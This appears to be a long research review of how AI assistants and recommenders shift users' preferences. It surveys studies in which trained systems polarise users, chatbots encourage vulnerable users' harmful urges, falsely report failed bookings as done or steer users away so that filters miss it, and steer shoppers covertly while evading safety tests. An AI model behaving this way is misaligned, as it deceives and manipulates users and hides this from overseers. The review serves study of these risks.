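Suppose a man's colleagues gradually stop answering emails at weekends. His AI assistant has learned from years of his Sunday replies, so it keeps drafting them, and he gives up the habit later than he would have without the assistant.

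In the model, society favours certain values, and these drift at a speed *v*. The user learns from society at a rate *w*, while the assistant updates its picture of her values at a rate λ. The assistant also pulls her towards that picture with a strength α, which Tomašev and colleagues call alignment strength. If the drift is steady, she ends up behind society by

(α + λ) ÷ (λ × *w*) × *v*

With the default settings of α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05, she is 40*v* behind. Without the assistant's influence she would be 20*v* behind, so it has doubled her lag. The assistant's picture of her is always *v* ÷ λ behind her, or 10*v* here, however strongly it influences her. She therefore can't tell from its accuracy how much it is slowing her down. Tomašev and colleagues describe a "trust trap", in which she keeps relying on an assistant that fits her well while both lose touch with the world.

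They prove that, with steady drift, the combined error of the user and her assistant rises with the strength of the assistant's pull (α), so any fixed level of pull adds error. They also simulate sudden changes in what society favours. After an extreme change, people whose assistants pulled weakly (α = 0.1) recovered quickly, while those whose assistants pulled strongly (α = 0.5) stayed badly out of step and kept using their assistants heavily.

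Society may slow down too, since its institutions respond to what people value. Let κ be the rate at which they respond. The speed of change in society is then

*v* ÷ (1 + (κ ÷ *w*) × (1 + α ÷ λ))

If κ equals *w*, society changes at half its original speed when assistants have no influence, and at a third of the original speed when α equals λ. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation.

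They connect their result to Pettigrew's weighted average. An assistant that learns only from its user's past values gives all the weight to her past selves and none to her future ones. They also draw on Paul's work to warn that such an assistant could keep people from experiences that might have changed them.

The model uses no data on real users, so it shows only how this could happen. The theorem also depends heavily on the assumption that the assistant can only pull the user towards a picture built from her past, so more influence always makes her slower. A real assistant might instead tell the man that his colleagues no longer expect replies on Sundays.

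The model also treats fitting in with society as success. Tomašev and colleagues say they aren't making an ethical claim, and that resisting society can sometimes be a moral necessity. If a society were becoming crueller, an assistant that kept its user 40*v* behind would be helping her.

This matters for the proposed remedy, which is to weaken the assistant's influence when the user's values fall behind society's and restore it once she has caught up. Somebody would have to tell the assistant which values are appropriate now.

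A faster learning rate avoids this difficulty. If λ rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the user's lag falls from 40*v* to 24*v*, close to what it would be without the assistant's influence, and the assistant only has to watch the user. But Tomašev and colleagues warn that rapid updating could make an assistant swing back and forth. An assistant that treated every new request as a change of values would also drop Alice's rule on the first Friday she was hungry.

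## Whether training rewards systems for changing users

Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist was the best policy under several objectives a designer might choose. Common ways of training AI systems may reward making users easier to please, even though no company would tell its engineers to do that.

In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions, receives scores, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that scored well. For recommenders, the score usually comes from clicks or likes, and for chatbots it often comes from people's ratings. Either way, the score comes from a person whom the system's actions may already have changed.

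Suppose a developer scores the grocery agent by the share of items the woman keeps. She is fussy about tomatoes and sends back one box in five, but once she is used to ready-made sauce, she keeps nearly every jar. The agent can raise its score by choosing better tomatoes or by getting her used to the sauce. If versions of the agent that send more jars score higher, training will favour them, even if nobody thought of changing her habits.

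This is an influence incentive, which a training objective creates when changing the user is the best way to score well. In the 2024 paper that describes Bob, Carroll and colleagues define an objective as having this incentive if every optimal policy under it makes the person's preferences develop differently than they would have with a system that does nothing.

They also roughly match common training methods to two of the objectives they compare, both of which favoured converting Bob. Recommenders trained on clicks come closest to real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user likes at that moment. Chatbots trained on people's comparisons of finished answers come closer to final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it, when flattery, an air of authority or a missing fact may already have swayed them.

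### Making users easier to predict

A recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks can score better by improving its predictions or by making its users more predictable. It could make them more predictable by changing their interests or by driving away those who are hard to predict. When a system's own behaviour changes the data it later receives in this way, *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls it auto-induced distributional shift.

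The main finding of "Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" is that the choice of training method can change a system's behavior even when the objective stays the same. The paper calls an incentive "hidden" if a system behaves as though it weren't there. For example, a recommender that learns only from the next click normally can't discover that today's article affects next week's clicks.

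The researchers tested this with a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's score by half a point in the current round and raises it by one point in the next. An agent that always defects gets −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. But the researchers set the agents to count only the current round's points, so the agents should have learned to defect.

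With ordinary training, they did. The researchers then kept the rewards the same but added population-based training, which runs many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many agents now learned to cooperate, because those that had just cooperated tended to have higher scores when the agents were compared.

They also simulated a news recommender. Showing readers an article made them more interested in its topic, and they came back more often if they liked the top story. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but readers' interests also moved faster and further. Among recommenders more than 60 per cent accurate, those trained this way had changed their readers more for the same accuracy. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the influence into the simulation. The experiment tests whether a change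 of training method can make it stronger.

### Recommenders that plan ahead

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated users whose tastes could move around a circle. In two regions of the circle, users chose less randomly, so a recommender could satisfy them more reliably. A recommender trained to maximise engagement over a whole session moved users away from their original tastes and gathered them in one region. It got about 30 per cent more engagement than one that optimised only for the next choice. The second recommender also moved users in that direction, but much less.

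The researchers then used users' initial tastes to score the items those users had chosen from the long-term recommender. The total was slightly below zero, so the users were happily engaging with items that would have had no value to them at the start.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a more troubling kind of influence by simulating a recommender that showed each user 30 political articles, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking any other. In the simulation, articles from the opposing side made users more partisan, and so more likely to click articles from their own side. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this assumption on evidence that seeing opposing views on social media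 can increase polarisation.

The recommender learned a strategy with three stages. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying which side the user was on. In the second quarter, it mostly showed left-wing users right-wing articles, which few of them clicked. In the second half, it mainly showed them left-wing articles, which they were now more likely to click. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it used the same strategy on users it had not encountered in training. It showed centrists, whom it could not polarise, what they liked.

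A hypothetical example shows how this can increase total clicks. If eight right-wing articles raise a left-wing user's chance of clicking a left-wing one from 40 to 70 per cent, the recommender loses 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 expected clicks while showing those eight, then gains 15 × 0.3 = 4.5 over the last 15 articles.

Kasirzadeh and Evans say a recommender exploits user tampering if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned to make in a world where recommendations didn't affect people's preferences. This definition is useful because it doesn't require deciding what the software intends.

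Tampering gained the recommender surprisingly little. A crude alternative, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the user's favourite source, earned a similar number of clicks. Even so, every repeat of the training produced the tampering strategy. A company might therefore lose little by avoiding tampering, but it could also end up with a system that tampers by accident.

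### Chatbots trained to earn a thumbs-up

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran a similar test on chatbots. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model from Meta. Other language models played the users and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot on both, then repeated the process with the new version.

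They chose four settings where they expected trouble.

| Setting | What tended to earn good ratings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user describes a problem such as gambling, drinking or violent anger | Supporting the harmful urge | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| A user wants to book something, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the error | Not mentioning the error | Claim the booking succeeded, carry on as if nothing had failed, or talk the user out of it |
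| A user is unsure whether to do something risky, such as take up smoking | The user going ahead, because the simulation then gave them a good experience | Leave out the risks |
| A user asks about politics | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before this training, the chatbot rarely behaved badly except in some conversations about risky decisions. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was considering taking medicine from work to sell, and the trained chatbot called the plan clever and offered advice on hiding it. Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which is more than three times the size of the Llama model.

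Real users probably would not all reward a chatbot therapist for encouraging them to drink, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with mostly users who gave good ratings for good advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful replies, the chatbot learned to identify those users and encourage them, while giving the others appropriate advice.

In that version, background notes described the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. In a follow-up where half the users were vulnerable, the notes differed only in saying that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot still learned to tell them apart by colour. When vulnerable and sensible users began with identical messages, the chatbot had to work out from the conversation which were which. It made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with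 vulnerable users and 20 per cent of those with the others.

This matters for personal agents, which keep far more detailed notes on their users. A profile that helps an agent remember someone's favourite coffee could also help it learn, during training, what kind of pressure works on that person.

### Tests and safeguards that missed the problem

Standard tests barely detected the change. Williams and colleagues tested the trained chatbots for toxic language and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and the scores were often about the same as before. When only 2 per cent of users in training had been vulnerable, the scores were no different from the original model's. This is unsurprising for one of the sycophancy tests, which checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question after the user suggests a wrong one, because nothing in a quiz would identify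 the user as one of the 2 per cent.

The researchers also added ordinary safety examples throughout training. Even when these made up three quarters of the data, the chatbot in the therapy setting remained nearly as harmful. But its scores on the standard tests improved, so a developer who relied on those tests might have thought the problem was solved.

Another safeguard used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. Filtering often helped, but none of the four versions tested worked best in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed the obvious cases, but the chatbot still learned to be harmful from the borderline ones that remained.

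In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. Instead, it learned to discourage people from booking at all, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. The filter often missed this, although it was instructed to count hiding an error as deception. Users may never find out why the chatbot discouraged them, whereas they would eventually discover a false claim that they had a ticket.

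The chatbot's stated reasons didn't help much either. When Williams and colleagues had a therapy chatbot write private notes before replying, the notes almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Some openly described manipulating users for their own benefit. Such notes may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply, so an inspector who found only kind intentions in them would learn little.

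### From simulated users to real ones

All these experiments had a built-in way for the system to gain from influencing users. Carroll and colleagues say they designed their 2022 simulation so that a recommender would act on its incentive to change people, and that some real settings may differ. Kasirzadeh and Evans designed theirs so that opposing articles polarised users. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the booking tool failed every time and risky decisions turned out well.

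These results show that if influencing people increases a system's reward, ordinary training methods can teach the system to do it, even when nobody has asked for it. They can't show how easily real people's preferences change, how long the changes last, or whether the people who are easiest to please are also the ones whose minds are easiest to change.

Williams and colleagues call their result "feedback gaming", and think "tampering" is a better word for deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes in a person's values. The booking chatbot earned good ratings from people who still wanted their tickets, because they didn't know the booking had failed. The study is therefore stronger evidence that ratings can reward deception than that they reward changing what people want. The conversations about risky decisions come closest to showing a change in what people want, since the chatbot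 altered what users chose to do.

They did not experiment on real users, partly for ethical reasons, but cite a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues. The study found that training on human judgements could make language models better at convincing evaluators that wrong answers were right.

The best-known case outside the laboratory began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Its responses flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

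In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour more agreeable answers. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Tests before release had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release it measured sycophancy.

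This fits what Williams and colleagues had found, including the reassuring test results. But OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell from its account how much of the effect came from the ratings. The episode also doesn't show that anyone's preferences changed, only that OpenAI had released an overly agreeable model.

### Penalising changes in preferences

The most direct remedy is to penalize the system during training for influencing users. Carroll and colleagues (2022) train a model on past sessions to infer users' tastes and predict how those tastes will change. They then use the model to simulate how a new recommender would affect users before its release.

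The next step is to judge each item by two sets of tastes besides the user's current ones: those she started with, and those she would have had with random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender. The penalised recommender has to do well by all three sets.

| Recommender | Engagement | Judged by initial tastes | Judged by tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
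| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Next choice only, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalty kept users much closer to both reference points. The first column is more informative than the last two, because a system trained on those two would be expected to do better on them. The long-term recommender lost about 30 per cent of its engagement. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but it would probably matter to a company that depends on advertising.

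These figures come from training with direct access to the simulated users. A real company would have to rely on a model of its users, and the researchers tested that too. The model overestimated the unpenalised recommender's score by initial tastes, at 1.28 instead of −0.08. But it still ranked the penalised recommender higher, and penalised training based entirely on the model worked nearly as well as training with direct access.

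Like the influence budget, a penalty of this kind also counts welcome changes against the system, such as helping Daniel come to love jazz.

### Ignoring gains made through the user

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), think it is hard, and perhaps unethical, to specify which preferences people should have. They instead try to remove the system's incentive to change preferences, without rewarding or punishing any particular change.

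Their method separates the ways an action can raise the score. If the grocery agent sends a jar of sauce, the score may rise because the woman enjoys the jar, or because the jar changes her taste and she enjoys later jars more. A path-specific objective counts only the first effect. It scores each action as if her preferences had developed the way they would have under some default action.

Suppose she rates a dinner with home-made sauce at 6 and one with sauce from a jar at 4, but after one jar her rating for jars rises to 7. Over ten dinners, home-made sauce scores 60 and jars score 4 + (9 × 7) = 67, so an agent with an ordinary objective buys jars. If buying tomatoes is the default, the path-specific objective scores every jar at 4, for a total of 40, and the agent buys tomatoes.

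But the agent may still change her. If the shop runs out of tomatoes for a month, the agent will have a good reason to send jars, and she may get used to them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore assume that people's preferences are "stable", meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare this to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but stays shut if someone fumbles with it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, but admit that nobody knows how to prove that something is stable. Eating habits seem less stable, because people slip into them without anyone trying to bring that about.

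This objective is also hard to apply in practice. It needs a quantity that no experiment can measure, except for effects that take a single step, because it combines the results of one action with the preferences that would have followed another. A developer has to trust a causal model of the user instead. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise a similar problem for the related idea of rewarding a recommender according to a fixed model of the user's tastes. If the user became interested in politics on her own, the recommender might keep showing her very little of it.

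Neither remedy protects Derek, the reluctant poet. Carroll and colleagues (2024) treat both as similar to the natural shifts reward, under which the assistant still pushes him into a life he hates.

### Planning less far ahead

A system that plans only a few steps ahead can't learn to influence users in ways that take longer than that. It also has less time to make up for an unpopular first step, as Bob's case showed. In the 2022 simulation, the recommender that considered only the next choice changed people less than the long-term one, though it got less engagement.

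Limiting how far ahead a system plans does not always protect users. The therapy chatbot became harmful even in conversations where it gave only one reply. Williams and colleagues also tried training over as many as ten steps, but the training was too unstable to show whether longer planning makes manipulation worse.

Krueger and colleagues' game shows another weakness. Agents set to maximize only immediate reward learned to give up some of it for later reward once a second layer of selection was added. Companies may create such a layer without noticing. If a company trains ten recommenders to maximize immediate results and keeps the one with the best subscriber numbers after six months, it is still selecting for long-term effects on people.

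To fix the problem, they kept moving the agents between copies of the environment, so that when one agent made an investment, another usually got the benefit. This nearly eliminated the problem in most versions of the game but did not work well in the news simulation.

### Waiting until the consequences are known

Feedback collected straight after a conversation rewards whatever seems good at the time. *RLHS* (2025) proposes showing evaluators a simulated future before they rate the conversation. A traveller might give five stars to a chatbot that says her flight is booked, but she would give a lower rating after seeing a simulation in which she is turned away at the airport.

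In simulations of three kinds of consultation and in experiments with people, this method served users' interests better than training on immediate feedback, and satisfaction stayed high. The improvement partly carried over between tasks. The researchers acknowledge that one simple simulated outcome may not capture the effects of advice over many stages.

Judging a reply in hindsight is a good remedy when people would object to the reply if they knew its results, but a much weaker one when the reply changes what they object to. By June, for example, the woman may give her grocery agent five stars because she now prefers the jar.

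## How far people's choices are steered

An agent can't help someone shop without influencing what she buys. It has to put one item first, describe it and leave most of the others out. Simulations suggest that systems can learn during training to exploit this influence, but only studies of real people can show how much it affects them. Such studies also need a way to tell objectionable influence from ordinary influence, because a friend who recommends a novel also steers people's choices.

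### When influence counts as manipulation

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. Influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by asking herself what was affecting her. The weaknesses include biases most people share, such as a tendency to follow the crowd, and personal vulnerabilities, such as a particular fear or a shortage of money. Software that keeps a detailed profile of someone is well placed to find her personal vulnerabilities.

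On this account, persuasion and coercion are both open, in that the other person usually knows what is happening. A persuader gives her reasons to weigh, while a coercer leaves her only one acceptable option. Lying is one form of manipulation, as when a man gets his partner to clean the house by falsely telling her that her mother is coming to visit. But a manipulator can also play on someone's desires and emotions without creating a false belief.

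Some nudges are manipulative by this definition. A cafeteria that puts the healthier food at eye level is plausibly manipulating its customers, because it relies on a bias they don't notice, though Susser and colleagues add that the benefits may still justify it. A nutrition label isn't manipulative, because it informs shoppers and encourages them to think.

Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. In an example he takes from Barnhill, a father thinks New York is too dangerous for his daughter to visit. He tells her all weekend that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes, and she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. In another, from Gorin, someone competing with a recovering alcoholic for a promotion keeps offering her drinks and praising drunkenness, and makes no secret of the aim.

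Susser and colleagues suspect that people who openly tempt or guilt-trip others have usually tried to hide it and failed. That may be true of many parents, but not of the rival at work, who hides nothing and still seems manipulative.

If manipulation can be open, it becomes harder to separate from other kinds of influence. Klenk points out that if the daughter knows what her father is doing and willingly goes along with it, it isn't obvious what he has done wrong, and if she doesn't go along willingly, he seems to have coerced her. His solution was to define manipulation as careless influence. *Rethinking Manipulation* explains that he has since replaced "careless" with "indifferent" because people took "careless" to mean that manipulators were lazy, when many of them plan with great care. On this definition, manipulators are indifferent to whether their influence reveals good reasons to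 the other person.

This account fits the rival at work well, but it fits the father less well. In Barnhill's story, he thinks his daughter ought to feel guilty, so he may believe he is giving her a good reason to stay at home.

### Manipulation that nobody intended

These accounts mostly concern people, who sometimes use software as a tool. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) ask when an AI system itself manipulates someone, even if its designers never meant it to. They consider four criteria and find problems with each.

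| Criterion | What it means for an AI system | Reason to require it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Influencing the person improves the system's score in training | Much of the manipulation that systems learn will probably come from such incentives | A system may not act on an incentive, and could manipulate someone by chance without one |
| Intent | The system acts as if it were planning how its influence will serve an objective | Otherwise, a single accident while the system is trying things out could count | Researchers don't agree on how to measure it |
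| Covertness | The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her | She can't consent to influence she doesn't know about, and may fail to resist it | It is unclear what exactly she has to be unaware of |
| Harm | The influence leaves her worse off | Preventing harm is the main purpose of the definition | People disagree about which changes are harmful |

Software can have intent in this sense without having a mind. One possible test is to change how a system's actions affect people and see whether it adapts. Suppose the grocery agent has been substituting jars of sauce for tomatoes, and the woman starts sending the jars back. If the agent then suggests recipes that call for the same jars, and keeps trying other ways to get her to accept them whenever one fails, its behaviour looks planned. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* uses a weaker standard,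 requiring only that the influence not be accidental.

Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They class influence that someone knows about as persuasion if she accepts it and coercion if she doesn't. Klenk's examples fit this division poorly, since the daughter resents the pressure but could still get on the plane. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) more cautiously treats covertness as a good but sometimes misleading sign of manipulation.

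Harm may be the hardest criterion to apply. Making organ donation the default greatly increases the number of registered donors, partly because changing a default takes effort. Some people would call this beneficial manipulation, while others would say it harms people by bypassing their judgement. Treating all intentional influence as manipulation would be simpler, but then a program that orders maths exercises to help pupils learn most would also count as manipulation.

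*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be fully autonomous even while being manipulated. If so, researchers have to test whether manipulative technology reduces people's autonomy, rather than assume that it does by definition.

### A bookshop with sponsored titles

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how well a chatbot can steer shoppers. They recruited 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read e-books and told them they would receive one book of their choice. The catalogue had 5,495 real Kindle titles taken from lists of readers' favourites, and the average price was $7.40.

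Software randomly picked a fifth of the books each person saw and designated them as sponsored, so the sponsored books suited people no better than the others on average. Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

The researchers compared five groups of about 400 people. One group used a search engine that moved sponsored books to the top of each page. Another used a chatbot that listed them first but described every book neutrally. The other three groups used chatbots told to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. One of these chatbots came with a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and another was also told to hide what it was doing. Each chatbot conversation used a model chosen at random from three American ones (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5) and two Chinese ones (Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2).

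| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuading chatbot that hid its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Putting the search engine's results into a conversation made little difference, and that difference could be due to chance. But instructing the models to persuade led about 39 more people in every hundred to pick a sponsored book, compared with the search engine. The five models didn't differ detectably in how persuasive they were.

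The researchers asked people whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had promoted. The detection score is the share of the books a person named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias. Most people scored zero. Only 22.3 per cent of those who used the ordinary persuading chatbot reported any bias, although 80 per cent of the books they named were sponsored.

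### How the chatbots did it

The persuading chatbots praised the sponsored books warmly, often linking them to what the reader had said she liked, and played down the alternatives. A chatbot might spend four sentences on why a sponsored novel is perfect for someone who loves the sea, then describe another book as "a historical mystery, a little slow in places". The chatbots rarely made outright false claims in favour of the sponsored books.

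Salvi and colleagues found that people were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had added warnings about the other books or described them flatly. Linking the sponsored book to the reader's tastes also predicted that choice, but less strongly. These are correlations, because the models chose their own tactics, and some readers may have both drawn more of these tactics from the chatbot and been easier to persuade.

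The chatbot that hid its aim used milder versions of the same tactics. It steered fewer people but was harder to detect, which may suit a company worried about its reputation.

The labels lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, a surprisingly small drop that could be due to chance. The researchers designed the study to detect differences of about ten points, so they could easily have missed a smaller benefit. The people who saw labels also took part about two weeks after those who didn't.

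Readers can learn from a "Sponsored" label that somebody has an interest in the book, but not that the chatbot has described the other four books less favourably because of that interest. People who think manipulation must be covert could disagree about whether the labelled chatbot manipulated anyone, since the label disclosed its aim but not its method. The answer is clearer on Klenk's account. The books the chatbot praised were chosen at random, so its praise can't have been an attempt to show readers which book they had most reason to choose.

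This matters for agents that ask before they buy. Even if the woman has to approve every basket, the agent can influence her decision when she knows the tomatoes only from its description.

### Changed choices, not changed tastes

After choosing, people could keep their book or take a $1 bonus instead. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no reliable difference between the groups. The researchers then explained the experiment, said which books had been sponsored, and offered the choice again. The share keeping their book fell by 1.2 percentage points in the search group, 3.2 points in the neutral chatbot group and about 5 points in each group with a persuading chatbot. If 35 per cent kept their book at first, a five-point fall means about one in seven of them then gave it up.

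Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. That seems too strong, because more than 60 per cent of people in every group preferred a dollar to a book that would usually cost several times as much. But people valued the books they had been talked into about as much as others valued theirs. This would make sense if many books in a catalogue of favourites suit a given reader equally well. Steering her from one to another might then matter very little to her but a lot to the publishers.

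The stakes were also low, since participants weren't spending their own money and could put down a dull novel. People might be more careful when choosing a laptop or a pension, or they might rely on the chatbot even more because they know less about the options. The researchers later found they couldn't deliver the books, so they paid participants the price of their book instead. Nobody knew this during the experiment, so it shouldn't have affected the choices.

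The chatbots changed what people chose, but the experiment doesn't show that they caused a lasting shift in preferences. Most participants probably had no ranking of these particular books beforehand, so the chatbot may have helped create a preference rather than replace an old one. The session took about 11 minutes, and nobody followed up with the participants afterwards. People who used the chatbots enjoyed the experience more than those who used the search engine, but were no more confident that their book suited them and no more likely to say they would read it within a month.

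To test for a lasting change in taste, researchers could steer some people towards thrillers, then bring them back a month later and give them a neutral search engine. If they chose more thrillers than people who hadn't been steered, their tastes would probably have changed. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites a study by Shen and colleagues in which agents with hidden incentives changed people's beliefs during conversations about everyday advice, but those changes were also short-term.

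### Following a chatbot's suggestions

Some steering is open. For example, a chatbot answers a question about a sore knee, then offers to draw up an exercise plan, and the user says yes. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers asked 300 people in the United States and four European countries to request their ChatGPT histories and donate them. The participants had written most of the messages before they heard of the study, so they had little reason to behave differently for the researchers.

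The histories contain about 825,000 exchanges, each made up of a message and a reply. Karnam and colleagues counted an exchange as successful steering if ChatGPT ended with a follow-up question or suggestion and the user took it up. This happened in 18.3 per cent of exchanges. In another 24.6 per cent, ChatGPT made a suggestion that the user didn't take up. Users therefore took up about 43 per cent of ChatGPT's suggestions.

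Before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, users followed at least one suggestion in about 11 per cent of ChatGPT conversations. The share later rose to almost 50 per cent. Part of this increase may come from longer conversations, which give ChatGPT more chances to make suggestions. If a user follows a suggestion in one exchange out of ten, a conversation of two exchanges has a 19 per cent chance of including at least one followed suggestion, and a conversation of six has a 47 per cent chance. But the share of individual exchanges in which users followed a suggestion also rose after the release, so longer conversations don't explain the whole increase.

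These figures are rough. GPT-4o did the labelling, and its labels for steering matched human checkers' labels 75 per cent of the time in a sample of 50 conversations. The participants were all regular users, with at least 100 conversations each.

Taking up a suggestion isn't evidence of manipulation either. The man with the sore knee may have been about to ask for a plan anyway, or may be glad that ChatGPT suggested it. To measure how much the suggestions change what people do, OpenAI could switch them off for a random group of users and compare what the two groups go on to ask.

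The differences between types of conversation are more worrying. Users followed at least one suggestion in 42.3 per cent of conversations where they treated ChatGPT as a companion, but in 25.3 per cent of those where they treated it as an adviser. They also revealed personal information in more than 35 per cent of companion conversations and in about 20 per cent or less of the others. So people follow ChatGPT's suggestions most readily in the conversations that could also reveal the most about their weaknesses.

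### Distortion in ordinary conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for more serious effects in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team had Claude models rate the conversations and summarise the patterns to protect users' privacy.

They looked for three kinds of distortion:

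- Reality distortion affects what a user believes. For example, Claude might confirm a man's suspicion that his colleagues are spying on him.
- Value judgement distortion affects what a user thinks is right or good. A woman might ask whether her boyfriend is a bad person and accept Claude's verdict without consulting her own values.
- Action distortion affects what a user does. Someone might let Claude write every message to his wife and send them unchanged.

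Severe potential for distortion was rare, even for reality distortion, the most common kind, where it appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 such conversations. The other two kinds were rarer, though each appeared more than once in 10,000 conversations.

The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development.

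Sharma and colleagues measured potential rather than actual effects because a transcript rarely shows what someone's values are or what they did after closing the app. The man who lets Claude write to his wife therefore counts as being at risk even if every message says exactly what he means.

They also searched for signs that a distortion had actually occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048 per cent of conversations and actual action distortion in 0.018 per cent, but no cases of value judgement distortion.

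Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, because people who regret taking Claude's advice may never tell it. That is plausible, but with events this rare, false alarms could also inflate the rates. The action distortion rate amounts to about 270 conversations out of 1.5 million. If the models wrongly flagged one conversation in 10,000, false alarms would account for 150 of those 270.

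The cases of action distortion are the most relevant to personal agents. In one group of about 50, people had sent partners, relatives or former partners messages that Claude had drafted or helped word, and many regretted it immediately. One reported phrase was "it wasn't me". These people had authorised the messages in the ordinary sense, by reading them and sending them themselves, but felt afterwards that someone else had spoken for them.

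In most of the conversations with potential for distortion, users asked Claude to confirm their suspicions or tell them what to do, and it did. It most often risked distorting people's beliefs by agreeing with them, and it seldom made up facts. A user could end up badly misled this way, but it doesn't fit Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation, because nobody was covertly pursuing an aim of their own.

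### Why users liked these conversations

Sharma and colleagues also studied a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each of the three kinds of distortion, interactions with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This finding supports the worry that training on ratings could encourage such replies. In a separate test, however, a model that Anthropic trained to score replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness did not clearly favour or discourage them.

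The ratings don't show that people liked the distortion itself. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. Someone going through a divorce may be grateful for an hour of sympathetic attention even if some of the advice was poor.

Users also gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief, as one would expect if they didn't realise it was false. Ratings were well below average where Claude had actually distorted users' actions or value judgements, but the researchers identified those cases partly by expressions of regret, so the low ratings are less informative.

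In the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June 2025. The increase also occurred within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal topics can't fully explain it. Newer Claude models may have contributed, but users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the increase to any one cause.

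### What a feed experiment can show

Social media feeds can steer people just by changing the order of posts. Carroll and colleagues cite studies in which changes to recommender algorithms affected users' moods, beliefs and preferences. They also note that companies have had to deliberately demote angry posts and clickbait, which may mean that the algorithms had learned to promote them. But such posts could also spread because people like writing and sharing them.

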